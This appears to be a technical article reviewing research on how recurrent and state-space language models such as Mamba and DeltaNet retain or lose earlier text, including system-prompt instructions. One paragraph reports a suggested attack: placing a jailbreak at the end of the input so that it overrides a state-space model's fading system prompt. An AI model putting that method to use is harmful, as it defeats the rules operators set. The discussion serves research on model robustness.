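To find out whether the state was too small, Lindqvist and Orvieto used *multi-query associative recall*, a test that Arora and colleagues introduced in 2023. The text begins with a list of key-value pairs, such as "K 4 T 9 B 2 M 7". Later, several keys reappear, and the model has to give the value for each, such as 9 after T and 4 after K. The pairs are random in every sequence, so the model can't learn them in training. Because several keys reappear, it can't succeed by keeping just one pair.

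A layer with a state of 1,024 numbers recalled about 32 pairs at best. With states of 256 and 4,096 numbers, the number of pairs recalled changed roughly in proportion. A larger vocabulary raised the state needed per pair from 32 numbers to 36. Varying the number of parameters about 16-fold while holding the state fixed made little difference. Accuracy fell gradually as the number of pairs grew, which fits interference between pairs better than a store that suddenly fills up.

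Each layer of the 340-million-parameter models has a state of 131,072 numbers, which should be enough for about 3,600 pairs at 36 numbers each. When the researchers trained single layers of that size on longer and longer lists, DeltaNet recalled 3,442 of 4,096 pairs in a text of about 16,000 tokens, and plain linear attention recalled 3,018. The language models have 20 layers each and were trained on texts of only 4,096 tokens, which have room for at most 2,048 such pairs. But their layers also have to keep track of grammar, topic and much else, so not all of their capacity is free for recall.

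Layers with equally large states can differ in how much of that state they use. When single layers were trained to copy 4,096 random tokens, plain linear attention got 91% right and Kimi Delta Attention got 49%. Each row of Kimi Delta Attention's state has its own decay factor. In 44% of the rows, training had made the decay so strong that half the content disappeared in less than one token, which made these rows almost useless for storage. Kimi Delta Attention still had the lowest loss of the four linear designs on ordinary text.

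Ordinary training developed little of this ability in the pretrained language models. Lindqvist and Orvieto gave each model a passage followed by a second copy, and measured what percentage of the copy's tokens it predicted correctly when it always had the correct preceding tokens. For passages of 2,048 tokens, softmax attention got 95% and DeltaNet 56%. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet scored about 50%, the same as when it had not seen the passage beforehand. Fine-tuning on copying raised this to 99.8%, but made the model much worse at predicting passages it had not seen before, where its accuracy fell from 49% to 22%.

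### Training for recall at a lower cost

If this kind of recall helps predict only 1.7% of tokens, the training signal for learning it is weak. Lindqvist and Orvieto made two changes to training that strengthen that signal while keeping most of the ordinary text.

One change was to copy passages averaging 64 tokens to a later point in the same text, until about 10% of the tokens were copies. This raised the share of repeated rare pairs from 1.7% to 2.9%.

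The other change gave more weight to tokens that depend on distant text. For each token, they compared the probability that the model gave it with the full context, $p_{\text{full}}$, and with a window of at most 512 tokens, $p_{\text{short}}$. The weight of the token in training was then

$$w = \begin{cases}\min(p_{\text{full}}/p_{\text{short}},\ 5) & \text{if } \ln(p_{\text{full}}/p_{\text{short}}) > 1\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

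For example, if the full context raises a token's probability from 10% to 40%, the token counts four times as much as usual. Tokens with fewer than 128 tokens of short context keep a weight of 1. The method can only strengthen recall that has already begun to develop, because if the model can't yet use a distant cue, the token's probability is about the same with the short context as with the full one, and the token gets no extra weight.

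The researchers applied both changes during the last 20% of training, keeping the architecture and number of tokens the same. The table gives the results for rare pairs that had last appeared at least 512 tokens earlier. The first two columns of figures compare each model with a softmax model with standard training, and the last column compares it with a softmax model with the same two changes.

| Model | Standard training (nats) | Both changes (nats) | Both changes, against softmax with both changes (nats) |
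|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | +0.46 | −0.04 | +0.32 |
| Gated Linear Attention | +0.56 | −0.03 | +0.34 |
| Gated DeltaNet | +0.39 | −0.09 | +0.28 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | +0.33 | −0.15 | +0.22 |

With the changes, all four linear models overtook the ordinary softmax model. However, softmax attention also benefits from the changes, and when both kinds of model have them, the gap shrinks by only 30–40%.

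The changes also helped the models find facts in documents. Kimi Delta Attention's accuracy rose from 21% to 39%, and to 49% when the researchers used both changes from the start of training. The softmax model scored 52% with standard training and 65% with both changes in the last fifth of training. However, the changes made the models somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Kimi Delta Attention's average perplexity on two standard tests rose from 27.8 to 29.7. Using the changes throughout training did not worsen prediction any more than using them only at the end.

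The improvement was uneven when the models had to write out a complete answer. In a test that required finding a number hidden in a long text, the Kimi Delta Attention model that had both changes throughout training succeeded 99% of the time at about 2,000 tokens, 40% at 4,000 and 97% at 8,000. A model that can recall an item may therefore still fail to do so under particular conditions.

### The short convolution and the learning rate

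In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, Boesch and Wee (2026) switched parts of a layer on and off one at a time, holding the state at 1,024 numbers, to see which parts help or hurt recall. Comparisons of whole architectures don't show this. Their models were tiny, with one layer and about 29,000 parameters, and had to recall up to 32 pairs.

The short convolution had the largest effect of any part. It mixes each token with the three before it and does not enlarge the recurrent state. In a list such as "K 4 T 9", the key and its value are separate tokens, and the convolution makes it easier for the layer to combine them before writing to the state. With 32 pairs, adding a convolution raised recall from 0.52 to 0.98 in Gated DeltaNet and from 0.15 to 0.59 in a Mamba-2 layer.

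Boesch and Wee found that the delta rule helped much less when a layer based on RWKV-7 also had a convolution. Without a convolution, the layer scored 0.65 with its delta-style erasing step and 0.39 without it. With a convolution, the scores were 0.99 and 0.96. Decay seemed to lower the score by 0.32 in the first three runs, but the difference was no longer significant after 20 runs of each model. The paper's discussion still cites the original figure.

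The size of the convolution's effect is disputed because it depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) trained more than 3,000 models on associative recall and copying in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*. Attention worked over a wide range of learning rates, but Mamba worked only in a narrow range and scored close to zero outside it. The rates tested in an earlier study could miss that range altogether. With a well-chosen rate, a one-layer Mamba scored 99% on recall with its convolution and 98% without it.

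Boesch and Wee checked this by training their models without a convolution at three learning rates. Gated DeltaNet reached 0.87 at its best rate, which reduced the benefit of the convolution from 0.47 to 0.13, but the Mamba-2 layer never got above 0.17. It is still unclear how much Mamba needs its convolution, because the two studies used different versions of Mamba at different sizes, and Boesch and Wee's implementation of Mamba-2 learns less well than the official one (0.59 against 0.87 in the same test). But both studies show that a badly chosen learning rate can make a recurrent design look incapable of a task it can learn.

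Okpekpe and Orvieto also found that a model's depth and width affect how well it copies. They trained a Mamba with 24 layers and a width of 1,024, the same shape as the best Mamba in Jelassi and colleagues' copying experiments, and it copied with 16% accuracy. A Mamba with the same number of parameters but 12 layers and a width of 1,408 reached 100%. If both had the same state dimension, the wider model had about 30% less state in total, though more in each layer, so total state size can't explain its higher accuracy.

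A convolution can also let a model solve a task without using its state. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Achilles' Heel of Mamba*, trained Mamba on a task in which two neighbouring marker tokens specified what to do with the number before them. When they cut the connections that carried this information through the recurrent state, the model's answers hardly changed, because it was using the convolution instead. The convolution also blends neighbouring tokens in a way that depends on their order, and Mamba had difficulty matching a sequence with its reverse. Adding a connection that bypassed the convolution greatly improved its performance.

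### A failure that different training removed

Boesch and Wee's clearest evidence about training comes from a task that needs very little memory. The model read four key-value pairs, then distracting tokens in the same format, and finally one question. Three fixed-state designs with two layers each did about as well as guessing, which gives 0.019. Their scores ranged from 0.014 to 0.023 across 45 runs with texts of 64, 128 and 256 tokens. Attention scored a perfect 1.000 in every run.

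Boesch and Wee attribute the poor recall to the training texts, each of which contained only one answer, at the very end. That gives the layer very little information about which tokens to write to the state and which to ignore. A full state can't be the reason, since a single Gated DeltaNet layer with a convolution had recalled 32 pairs almost perfectly. Decay doesn't fit the results either, because it should do more damage over longer gaps, and these models were at chance even with the shortest gap.

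The next experiment varied the distance between the pairs and the question during training, so that some examples had a short gap and were easy to learn from. Testing still used the full distance. This "distance curriculum" raised the score of an otherwise unchanged model from 0.021 to 1.000.

Seven of ten runs with the curriculum scored above 0.8. Without it, only one of ten did, even with several questions in each text. The models in these runs read the text in both directions, which an ordinary language model can't do while generating text. A version that read only forwards succeeded in five of ten runs with both the curriculum and the extra questions.

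Longer texts needed a more careful curriculum. At 512 tokens, all six runs failed when the gap grew on a fixed schedule, because it grew before the model had learned to handle the shorter one. All six succeeded when the gap grew only while the model's accuracy stayed above 0.6.

These are toy-scale models on artificial tasks, and when Boesch and Wee made the layers four times as wide, every design solved the basic recall test. They report that a similar curriculum also helped in language models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters they had converted from transformers. But the models that learned the task scored at chance on tokens left out of the recall training. These models had learned to look up particular symbols, which is much less useful than a general ability to retain whatever the user writes.

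### A few heads carry much of the gap

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, found that both transformer and Mamba language models retrieve information in two steps, and that a small number of heads perform most of this retrieval.

In a multiple-choice question with four options, a *gather head* collects the content of each option into that option's last token, usually a line break. At the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, an *aggregate head* in a later layer compares these four tokens and passes on the content of the relevant one.

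The researchers first removed the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer, keeping only those needed for MMLU. This smaller model still scored 66% on MMLU. When they disabled one gather head or one aggregate head, its MMLU score fell to about 25%, the level of guessing, while its score on tests of general knowledge stayed at 39%. The full model has other heads that can partly take over. Its accuracy at looking up values in a list of 20 pairs fell from 86% to 62% when the same aggregate head was disabled.

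The heads in Mamba models do the same job less precisely. Their weights spread onto neighbouring tokens, whereas a good transformer head puts nearly all its weight on the right one. Llama needed one aggregate head to keep 98% of its MMLU score. Llamba-8B, a Mamba-2 model trained to imitate Llama, needed two to keep 95%, and Falcon-Mamba-7B needed four to keep 86%.

The reading formulas help explain this. Suppose the right key scores 2 against the query and a wrong key scores 1. In softmax attention, the ratio of their weights is $e^{2-1}$, or about 2.7. Doubling the length of the query vector raises the scores to 4 and 2, and the ratio to $e^2$, or about 7.4, so a longer query can make the head focus on one item as sharply as necessary. In linear attention, the weights are the scores themselves, so doubling the query leaves the ratio at 2, and a sharp reading depends on keys that barely overlap.

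Bick and colleagues then measured how much of the gap comes from these heads. They trained each layer of a Mamba-2 model separately to imitate the matching layer of Llama. The resulting model scored 64% on general knowledge, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, where Llama scored 67%. Putting one of Llama's aggregate heads back raised the MMLU score to 44%, and adding a second raised it to 50%, closing half the gap with Llama. When they replaced whole layers one at a time, most replacements had little effect or lowered the score.

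Better training can also recover much of the difference on MMLU. The standard version of Llamba-8B, whose layers were also trained together, scores 61% without any attention heads. But at extracting facts from web pages, it scores only 20%, compared with Llama's 91%. Like the 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2, it learned to match answers to their letters but remained poor at retrieving exact details from text.

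### Storage, architecture or training

Bick and colleagues attribute the weak aggregate heads to the fixed size of the state. But a four-option MMLU question is short, and choosing a letter takes only two bits, so the more likely cause is that a linear layer reads its state imprecisely. Storage does set the upper limit for models trained only on recall, as shown by the steady rise in their recall with state size, but it is a poor explanation for mistakes in looking up entries in a 500-token phone book.

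The evidence that training limits recall is stronger, because recall improved in several experiments that changed only the training. It would not have improved this way if the models had been unable to store the information. The main weakness of this evidence is that the new ability was often narrow, appearing at some text lengths but not others or depending on the tokens used in training.

Architecture probably explains much of the remaining gap. With the same changes to training, softmax attention was still 0.22 to 0.34 nats ahead of the linear models on distant rare pairs, although more recall training might close more of that gap. Architecture and training also overlap as explanations. For example, Mamba's design allows it to train successfully only within a narrow range of learning rates.

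Storage capacity matters least for a short standing instruction, so a model that loses one either hasn't learned to protect it or can't read it back precisely enough. Ordinary web text rarely contains a rule that governs everything after it, so training on it probably gives a model little practice at keeping one. Fine-tuning on conversations with system prompts should give it more practice, but none of these experiments measured how much that helps.

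## How earlier text fades from a fixed-size state

An instruction that fits easily in the recurrent state can still fade, because every later token changes that state. Decay shrinks old content, and new writes can obscure it. These problems are different, and a remedy for one can make the other worse.

### What is left of a token

Whatever token $i$ wrote shrinks once for every token that follows it. If $\alpha_j$ is the decay factor at token $j$, the share left by token $t$ is the product

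$$r_{i,t} = \alpha_{i+1}\,\alpha_{i+2}\cdots\alpha_t$$

If the factor $\alpha$ is constant, a share of $\alpha^n$ remains after $n$ later tokens, and the half-life is $\ln 2/\ln(1/\alpha)$ tokens. The table applies these formulas to the instruction to answer in French, followed by 4,000 tokens of email.

| Constant factor | Half-life | Share left after 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 tokens | $3.5 \times 10^{-18}$ |
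| 0.999 | 693 tokens | 1.8% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 tokens | 67% |

These factors differ only slightly, but one preserves most of the instruction and another effectively deletes it. Keeping half of the instruction until the end of the thread requires a factor of at least 0.99983.

If the state held only the remaining 1.8% of "French", the model could scale it up and read it. But the state also holds the last email tokens at close to full strength, so a token written as strongly as "French" at the end of the thread would have about 55 times the weight of "French".

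In Mamba, the factor at token $j$ is $e^{\Delta_j A}$, so multiplying the factors adds up the selection gates. Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *DeciMamba*, use this to write the product as

$$r_{i,t} = e^{A(\Delta_{i+1} + \Delta_{i+2} + \cdots + \Delta_t)}$$

The number of tokens therefore affects the share left only through the sum of their gates. If $A = -1$ and each of the 4,000 email tokens has a gate of 0.0001, the gates add up to 0.4, which leaves 67% of the instruction. If one more token then has a gate of 3, it leaves 5% of that, or 3.3% of the original. It would take 30,000 of the email tokens to cause the same reduction. Yarden and colleagues describe a high gate as nearly resetting the state.

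Such a reset affects only the part of the state that shares the gate. Mamba-2 has one gate per head, and the original Mamba has one per channel, where a channel processes one number of the token's vector. Each channel of the original Mamba also has several state entries with different values of $A$, which are negative integers before training. A gate of 0.1 keeps 90% of an entry with $A = -1$ but only 37% of one with $A = -10$. Mamba therefore has no single half-life, and the same sentence can fade from one entry within a few words but last for thousands of tokens in another.

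### Fading and being covered up

Decay and interference can both make a model lose the French instruction, but they change what it reads from the state in different ways. In the earlier example, the French instruction had the key $(1, 0)$ and an English token had the overlapping key $(0.6, 0.8)$. If their values are now single numbers, $+1$ for French and $-1$ for English, a positive reading at $(1, 0)$ favours French and a negative one favours English.

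The table shows how that reading changes after repeated writes. The decay column uses a factor of 0.9 and new keys at right angles to the French key, so they don't interfere with it. The other two columns have no decay, and every write stores English under $(0.6, 0.8)$.

| Later writes | Decay only | Interference only | Delta rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
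| 2 | 0.81 | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.35 | −5.00 | 0.04 |

Decay weakens the reading but never changes its sign. Interference reverses the sign after two writes, but the instruction is still in the state, and a different query could recover it. The query $(0.8, -0.6)$ is at right angles to the English key, so it returns 0.8 times the French value and nothing of the English one. Once the later keys span the whole space, no nonzero query is at right angles to all of them.

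The delta rule stops the damage from building up. As in the earlier example, the first English write leaves 0.64 of the French value and adds 0.6 of the English one, which gives a reading of 0.04 here. Repeating the same write doesn't lower the reading further.

The delta rule does not remove the overlap between keys. After a single write, the French reading is lower than under plain addition, and writes under other overlapping keys keep removing French content. For example, a full-strength write under $(0.6, -0.8)$ would reduce the remaining 0.64 to 0.18. If the text kept alternating between these two keys, the French share would shrink towards zero. Plain addition would keep the instruction in the state, but later writes would obscure it.

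### Recency and over-smoothing

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, turned the decay product into a theorem about state-space models, the family that includes Mamba. They measured the influence of an earlier token $x_s$ on a later output $y_t$ by how much a small change in the token would change the output. In a single layer, this influence has an upper limit that falls exponentially with distance:

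$$\left|\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial x_s}\right| \le C e^{-\kappa(t-s)}$$

Here $C$ is a constant, and $\kappa$ grows in proportion to $\ln(1/A_{\max})$, where $A_{\max}$ is the largest decay factor anywhere in the layer. The theorem also covers Mamba's input-dependent gates. It assumes that each entry of the state decays separately, so it doesn't cover the delta rule, which mixes entries.

The theorem does not guarantee that influence fades much over a 4,000-token thread. If the largest factor is 0.9999, the limit falls by only a third after 4,000 tokens. How quickly influence fades in a real model depends on the factors it learned. Wang and colleagues therefore also measured influence in Mamba models of several sizes, and found the exponential decline before and throughout training. *The Illusion of State* (2026) derives lower bounds on memory that match its upper bounds, and extends the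 analysis to gated layers like Mamba's.

To test whether this affects retrieval, Wang and colleagues hid a statement in a long document and asked models to retrieve it. The statement contained a deliberate factual error, so the models couldn't answer from what they had learned in training. Mistral-7B, a transformer, did about equally well wherever the statement was. Mamba-Codestral-7B did better when the statement was near the end than when it was near the beginning, where a system prompt would be.

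They also trained models to classify small images, fed in as sequences of 1,024 pixels, with the answer read out after the last pixel. Replacing the last 32 pixels with noise cut Mamba's accuracy from 67% to 13%, while replacing the first 32 cut it only to 66%. The transformer's accuracy fell more when the noise was at the beginning, from 58% to 45%, than when it was at the end, where it fell to 54%.

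Wang and colleagues infer from these image tests that a user could bypass a state-space model's system prompt by putting a jailbreak, text designed to make a model break its rules, at the end of the input. They add that fine-tuning may not help, because the bias exists whatever the model's weights. But they didn't test system prompts, and under their theorem training can slow the decay by raising the largest factor. The risk is plausible, but these results don't show how large it is.

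Adding layers might help, since each layer can carry information further than the one below. Wang and colleagues found that deeper Mamba models made better use of long texts, but only up to a point. When trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, models with more than 48 layers did worse than models with 16.

They attribute this to *over-smoothing*, in which the vectors for different tokens become more alike with each layer. A recurrent layer computes something like a running average, which evens out differences. In a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba, differences between tokens shrank faster with depth than in a transformer of the same size. These measurements are better evidence than the accompanying theorem, which is weak for long texts. The theorem limits the differences between states to $1 - A_{\min}^{T-1}$ times the differences between inputs, where $A_{\min}$ is the smallest decay factor and $T$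 is the length of the text. Even if $A_{\min}$ is as high as 0.999, this multiplier is 0.98 at 4,000 tokens, so the theorem guarantees almost no smoothing per layer.

Reducing recency bias requires decay factors near 1, while reducing over-smoothing requires factors near 0. Wang and colleagues give the model both with a method they call polarization. It fixes the decay factor of one state entry at 1, so that the entry never decays, and that of another at 0, so that it holds only the current token. On associative recall with 256 key-value pairs, the non-decaying entry raised a two-layer Mamba's accuracy from 36% to 56%. With both fixed entries, a four-layer model's accuracy rose from 34% to 82%. A non-decaying entry would be a natural place to store a standing instruction, but later tokens can still write to it and interfere with the instruction.

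### Past the training length

A model can also forget too little. *Stuffed Mamba* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested Mamba-2 models trained on texts of 8,000 tokens by hiding a five-digit passkey in long filler text. All but the smallest model almost always found it in texts of up to 8,000 tokens, but beyond 16,000 their accuracy was poor or zero. They could fail even when the passkey was close to the end, where fading alone would not have erased it.

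The researchers found that the values in some heads grew sharply once the text was longer than the training texts. A few channels grew so large that when the layer rescaled its output to a normal size, the other channels shrank to nearly zero. This happened even when the input was only line breaks, so the cause can't have been a large amount of new information, although some models failed on certain prompts and not on others.

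Chen and colleagues argue that training had never forced these heads to forget. If the state is large enough to hold everything in an 8,000-token text, the model can do well by keeping it all, so it never learns to forget. The affected heads still held over 80% of the first token's content after 8,000 tokens, which at a constant rate would be a half-life of about 25,000 tokens. A Mamba-2 model trained from scratch on 512-token texts gave further evidence, as more training taught it to forget less. Its later checkpoints were better on short texts than the early ones, but they failed on longer texts, which the early ones had not.

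The 2024 version of the paper calls the failure "state collapse" and focuses on the exploding channels. The January 2026 version also analyses errors caused by overlapping keys, and it reports that some heads still keep over 99.7% of the first token after 8,000 tokens. In such a head, the French instruction would barely decay, so interference from overlapping keys would be the main danger.

Both versions report that a larger state gives the model more room but needs proportionally longer training texts to avoid the problem. After further training on long texts, a Mamba-2 model with only 370 million parameters found the passkey almost perfectly in 256,000 tokens, even though it had trained only on predicting ordinary text. The filler was repetitive, though, so the state had little new content to absorb, unlike with a long email thread.

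The researchers also tried fixes that need no training, all of which make the model hold on to less. The most direct one imitates a sliding window. It keeps a copy of the state from $r$ tokens ago, shrinks the copy by the decay since then and subtracts it from the current state:

$$h_t^{(r)} = h_t - (\alpha_{t-r+1}\cdots\alpha_t)\,h_{t-r}$$

The resulting state contains only information from the last $r$ tokens. This keeps the model fluent on very long texts, but it removes a system prompt completely once the prompt falls outside that window.

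Ben-Kish and colleagues reached nearly the opposite diagnosis. They trained a 130-million-parameter Mamba on the passkey task with 2,000-token texts, then tested it on texts of 16,000 tokens. In the longer texts, the weights linking the last outputs to the first tokens had vanished. In the two layers that normally carry information furthest, the sum of the gates grew exponentially with the length of the text, so the decay product fell toward zero. These layers had learned gates that worked for 2,000 tokens but erased the beginning of much longer texts.

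Language models trained on encyclopedia text showed the same limit. Ben-Kish and colleagues measured the average distance between the last output and the tokens that affected it. This distance still grew on texts longer than those in training, but it fell sharply as a share of the text's length.

Their remedy is to drop the tokens with the smallest gates before they enter the layers with the longest reach. Each of these tokens barely changes the state, but thousands of them together cause a good deal of decay. Dropping them let the model find the passkey in longer texts without retraining.

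Both diagnoses can be true of the same model. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Modulation*, measured the size of the states in a 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 as it read mathematical text. Between 1,000 and 64,000 tokens, the largest state grew from 131 to 1,158, while the smallest shrank from 0.0046 to 0.0005. They trace this to the fixed parameter $A$, which makes some parts of the model keep nearly everything and others almost nothing. Rescaling $A$ extended the usable length more effectively than rescaling the gates. An instruction at the start of a very long conversation is lost in the parts that keep almost nothing and obscured by later text in the parts that keep nearly everything.

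### Early and late items

An item's position in the text affects recall in more than one way. The passkey and image tests above and the experiments below did not use an instruction as the item to be remembered, so they show what happens to facts and tokens in general.

In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) gave Falcon Mamba 7B lists of 8 to 128 statements such as "Mike likes Sara", then asked it to complete one of them. The model recalled statements at the beginning and end of the list best and those in the middle worst, a pattern also seen when people recall lists.

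Decay alone can't explain the advantage of early tokens. An early token goes through every decay step that a later one does, plus earlier ones, so in any given entry of the state, the fraction of its original contribution that remains can't be larger than the later token's. Early tokens must benefit from something else, such as a stronger write or a better match with the query.

The researchers found channels suited to holding early items, in which more than 70% of the state entries kept at least 70% of their content from the first token to the end of the list. These channels were concentrated in a few layers. Cutting off their memory at the first statement sharply reduced recall of that statement, while doing the same to randomly chosen channels had little effect.

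"Long-term" memory here means memory over at most about 512 tokens, the length of the longest list at about four tokens per statement. A channel that kept 70% over that distance would keep about 6% after 4,000 tokens if it decayed at the same rate.

Random tokens between the list and the question lowered recall for all statements, but most of all for the latest ones, which weakened the advantage at the end of the list. Recall in the middle was also worse when every statement used the same verb. Airlangga and colleagues attribute this to the selection gate, but their account is inconsistent. They say repetition speeds up forgetting, while their own measurements link frequent repetition to smaller gates and slower forgetting.

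A comparison with transformers weakens the case that recurrent models favor recent text as a general rule. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025) tested four transformers and three recurrent models, one of which also uses attention over short stretches of text. Each prompt was a series of random tokens in which one token repeated at intervals and appeared again at the end. The researchers measured how much probability the model then gave to each token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the repeated token. Averaging over 5,000 prompts removed the effect of particular words.

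In this test, Falcon-Mamba favoured items near the beginning, while Mistral, a transformer, favoured those near the end. The transformers did not differ consistently from the recurrent models. In a second test, the prompt contained five short sequences, 200 random tokens apart, and the model had to continue one of them from a cue. Mamba and Falcon-Mamba were less reliable than the other models, particularly when the sequence was near the end, where recall should be best if earlier text simply fades with distance.

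Bajaj and colleagues also found that a small part of the model accounts for much of its recall. Removing the 5% of Falcon-Mamba's channels that contributed most to recall cut the recall signal by 93%, compared with 11% for random channels. When only 1% of channels were removed, though, removing random ones reduced the signal more than removing the top contributors, so the method doesn't reliably identify individual memory channels.

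Together with the hidden-statement test, these results show that placing an item at the start of the text does not consistently help or hurt a model's recall of it. The effect varies with the model and the kind of text, and can't be predicted from the architecture.

### Which words get lost

Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, studied which kinds of words are lost from Mamba's state. They ran a pretrained Mamba on texts of 4 to 256 tokens and trained a second Mamba to reconstruct each text from the first model's final state alone. This tests recall without giving the first model a cue or telling it in advance to remember anything.

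With the 130-million-parameter model, the overlap between original and reconstruction was 98.6 out of 100 for 4-token texts but only 66.6 for 256-token texts. Lack of space is unlikely to explain the drop, since any 256-token text fits in about 4,000 bits.

The models lost some kinds of text more than others. In news articles, the small model's reconstructions left out 51% of numbers and 36% of the words in names of organisations. A model with 1.4 billion parameters still left out 23% of the numbers and 12% of the words in those names. With 256-token texts, the small model scored 41.6 on mathematics and 69.7 on web pages, and it could reconstruct almost none of a sequence of random numbers. It also did worse on tweets in African American Vernacular English than on matching tweets in Standard American English.

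Rare words seem more likely to be lost. In a sample of the training data, each distinct number appeared 14 times on average, while each distinct determiner, such as "the", appeared about 16,000 times. The model lost determiners least. This is a correlation, and the researchers couldn't check whether rarity also explains the losses in dialect.

The paper contradicts itself on the effect of position. According to the text, words at the beginning were up to six times as likely to be missing as words at the end, but according to the caption of the graph of these results, errors were more common later. The paper therefore can't settle whether early or late items are lost more often.

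Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that some errors may come from the model that reconstructs the text from the state. A missing number could still be in the state in a form that this model had not learned to read, so the omission rates are upper estimates of forgetting. A wrong number may also be more harmful than a missing one. In one example, the reconstruction had 57 where the original had 42.

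The tests used web text, news, tweets and synthetic sequences, with no separate category for instructions. If instructions fade in the same way, "reply in at most 150 words" is more fragile than "keep your reply short". A model could retain that there is a word limit but lose the number, then follow the wrong limit.

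## When the instruction comes before the text it governs

A fixed-state model must choose what to keep as it reads, so it matters whether an instruction comes before or after the text. Suppose a user wants the date of one meeting from a 4,000-token email thread. If the request comes first, the model can look for that date and keep nothing else, but if it comes last, the model must already have kept every detail the user might ask about.

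A system prompt always comes before the text it governs. Trained fixed-state models make poor use of the advantage this order gives them, and a model also has to retain the instruction through all the text that follows.

### One fact or all of them

In *Just read twice*, Arora, Timalsina and colleagues (2024) made the effect of order precise using *set disjointness*, the problem of deciding whether two lists share any item.

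Suppose an email thread has 200 senders, and the user wants to know whether any of three people wrote in it. If each address takes 20 bits, the three addresses take 60. When the addresses come before the thread, the model can store them, compare each sender with them as it reads, and set one more bit if it finds a match. If the thread comes first, the user could later name any three people, so the model has to store all 200 senders, which takes about 4,000 bits. A compact encoding could reduce that, but the total would still grow with the number of senders.

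In a single reading, the memory needed therefore depends on the length of whichever list comes first. Arora and colleagues proved that if the whole prompt appears twice, a recurrent model can solve the problem with a state proportional in size to the shorter list, whatever the order. During the first reading, the model identifies the shorter list from the position of the marker between the two. If the shorter list comes second, the model stores it during that first reading and compares the longer list with it when the longer list appears again. Otherwise, the model stores the shorter list at the start of the second copy.

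The researchers also proved a lower limit, again with Alice and Bob. Alice has list $A$ and Bob has list $B$. Alice runs the model over her list and sends Bob the state, and Bob continues over his list. For another reading, Bob sends the state back. With $p$ readings, they exchange at most $2p$ messages, and a known result is that the total number of bits must grow in proportion to the shorter list. A state of $b$ bits must therefore satisfy

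$$b \ge \frac{c\,\min(|A|,|B|)}{2p}$$

where $c$ is a constant and $|A|$ and $|B|$ are the lengths of the lists. The limit falls as $p$ rises, so extra readings can make up for a small memory. For example, a model with room for only ten names could check 100 names in ten readings, ten at a time.

Showing the prompt twice instead of once does not lower the proven minimum number of layers for a family of convolution-based models that includes Hyena and H3.

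Arora and colleagues also trained small versions of Based to find the one item that two lists shared. They trained the models on lists of 4 to 256 items and tested them on lists of up to 768. The models did better when the shorter list came first, and the order tended to matter more in models with smaller states. A version that could draw on the whole input at once depended less on the order.

Prompt order can matter in ordinary language too. In *RWKV* (2023), a 14-billion-parameter RWKV model judged whether one statement follows from another. Reordering the prompt to suit a model that can't look back raised its F1 score from 44.2% to 74.8%. These problems are usually a few sentences long, so a shortage of memory probably didn't cause the lower score.

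### Reading the prompt twice

Arora and colleagues tested repetition on real text by giving 16 pretrained recurrent models six sets of questions about documents, once with a standard prompt and once with a prompt that contained the document twice. Repetition raised the average score by 11.0 points. The table compares a Mamba model with a transformer, both with 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens. Each cell shows the score with the standard prompt, then the score with the document repeated.

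| Source of the questions | Typical text length (tokens) | Mamba (% correct) | Transformer (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical-device documents | 1,000 | 41.9 → 55.7 | 83.7 → 89.2 |
| Web pages | 1,000 | 32.6 → 45.4 | 50.8 → 65.0 |
| Natural Questions (search queries) | 1,000 | 26.9 → 33.9 | 32.8 → 37.5 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 310 | 54.9 → 56.7 | 56.6 → 58.8 |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic) | 237 | 20.4 → 33.8 | 21.5 → 37.9 |
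| SQuAD (encyclopedia passages) | 152 | 31.5 → 53.5 | 41.1 → 58.1 |
| Average | | 34.7 → 46.5 | 47.8 → 57.8 |

Mamba gained 11.8 points and the transformer 10.0, so the gap between them shrank only from 13.1 to 11.3 points. For models trained on 10 billion tokens, it shrank from about 17 points to about 13.

Most of Mamba's gain probably has little to do with the size of its state. Its largest improvement, 22 points, came on the encyclopedia passages, which were the shortest texts. Any text of 152 tokens fits in about 2,400 bits, far less than a single layer's state can hold. The transformer, whose cache keeps the whole text, gained 17 points on the same passages.

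In both designs, each token's vector can draw only on earlier tokens, so when the question comes last, the model processes the whole document without it. The transformer still has every key and value from the document when it reaches the question, but it computed them without the question. If the document is repeated after the question, the vectors in the second copy can reflect the question.

In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) found the same benefit in seven commercial models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. When the models answered without reasoning first, repeating the prompt significantly improved results in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly worsened none. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy at giving the 25th name in a list of 50 rose from 21% to 97%. Adding full stops until the prompt was equally long did not help,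 so the benefit came from the repeated content. On multiple-choice tests, the gains were smaller when the question came before the options, as one would expect if repetition mainly corrects for order.

The benefit mostly disappeared when the models reasoned step by step, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties. Leviathan and colleagues note that models often start such reasoning by restating the question anyway. Later work on transformers also found smaller gains. In *Replay Before You Reply* (2026), repetition raised a Qwen model's average score by 3.09 points when it was required to answer directly, but by only 0.67 points with default prompts. *PARTREP* (2026) reports that repeating the full prompt helped a small Qwen model on average but lowered its scores on some exam-style tests, and that repeating only selected parts gave nearly the same average gain without those losses.

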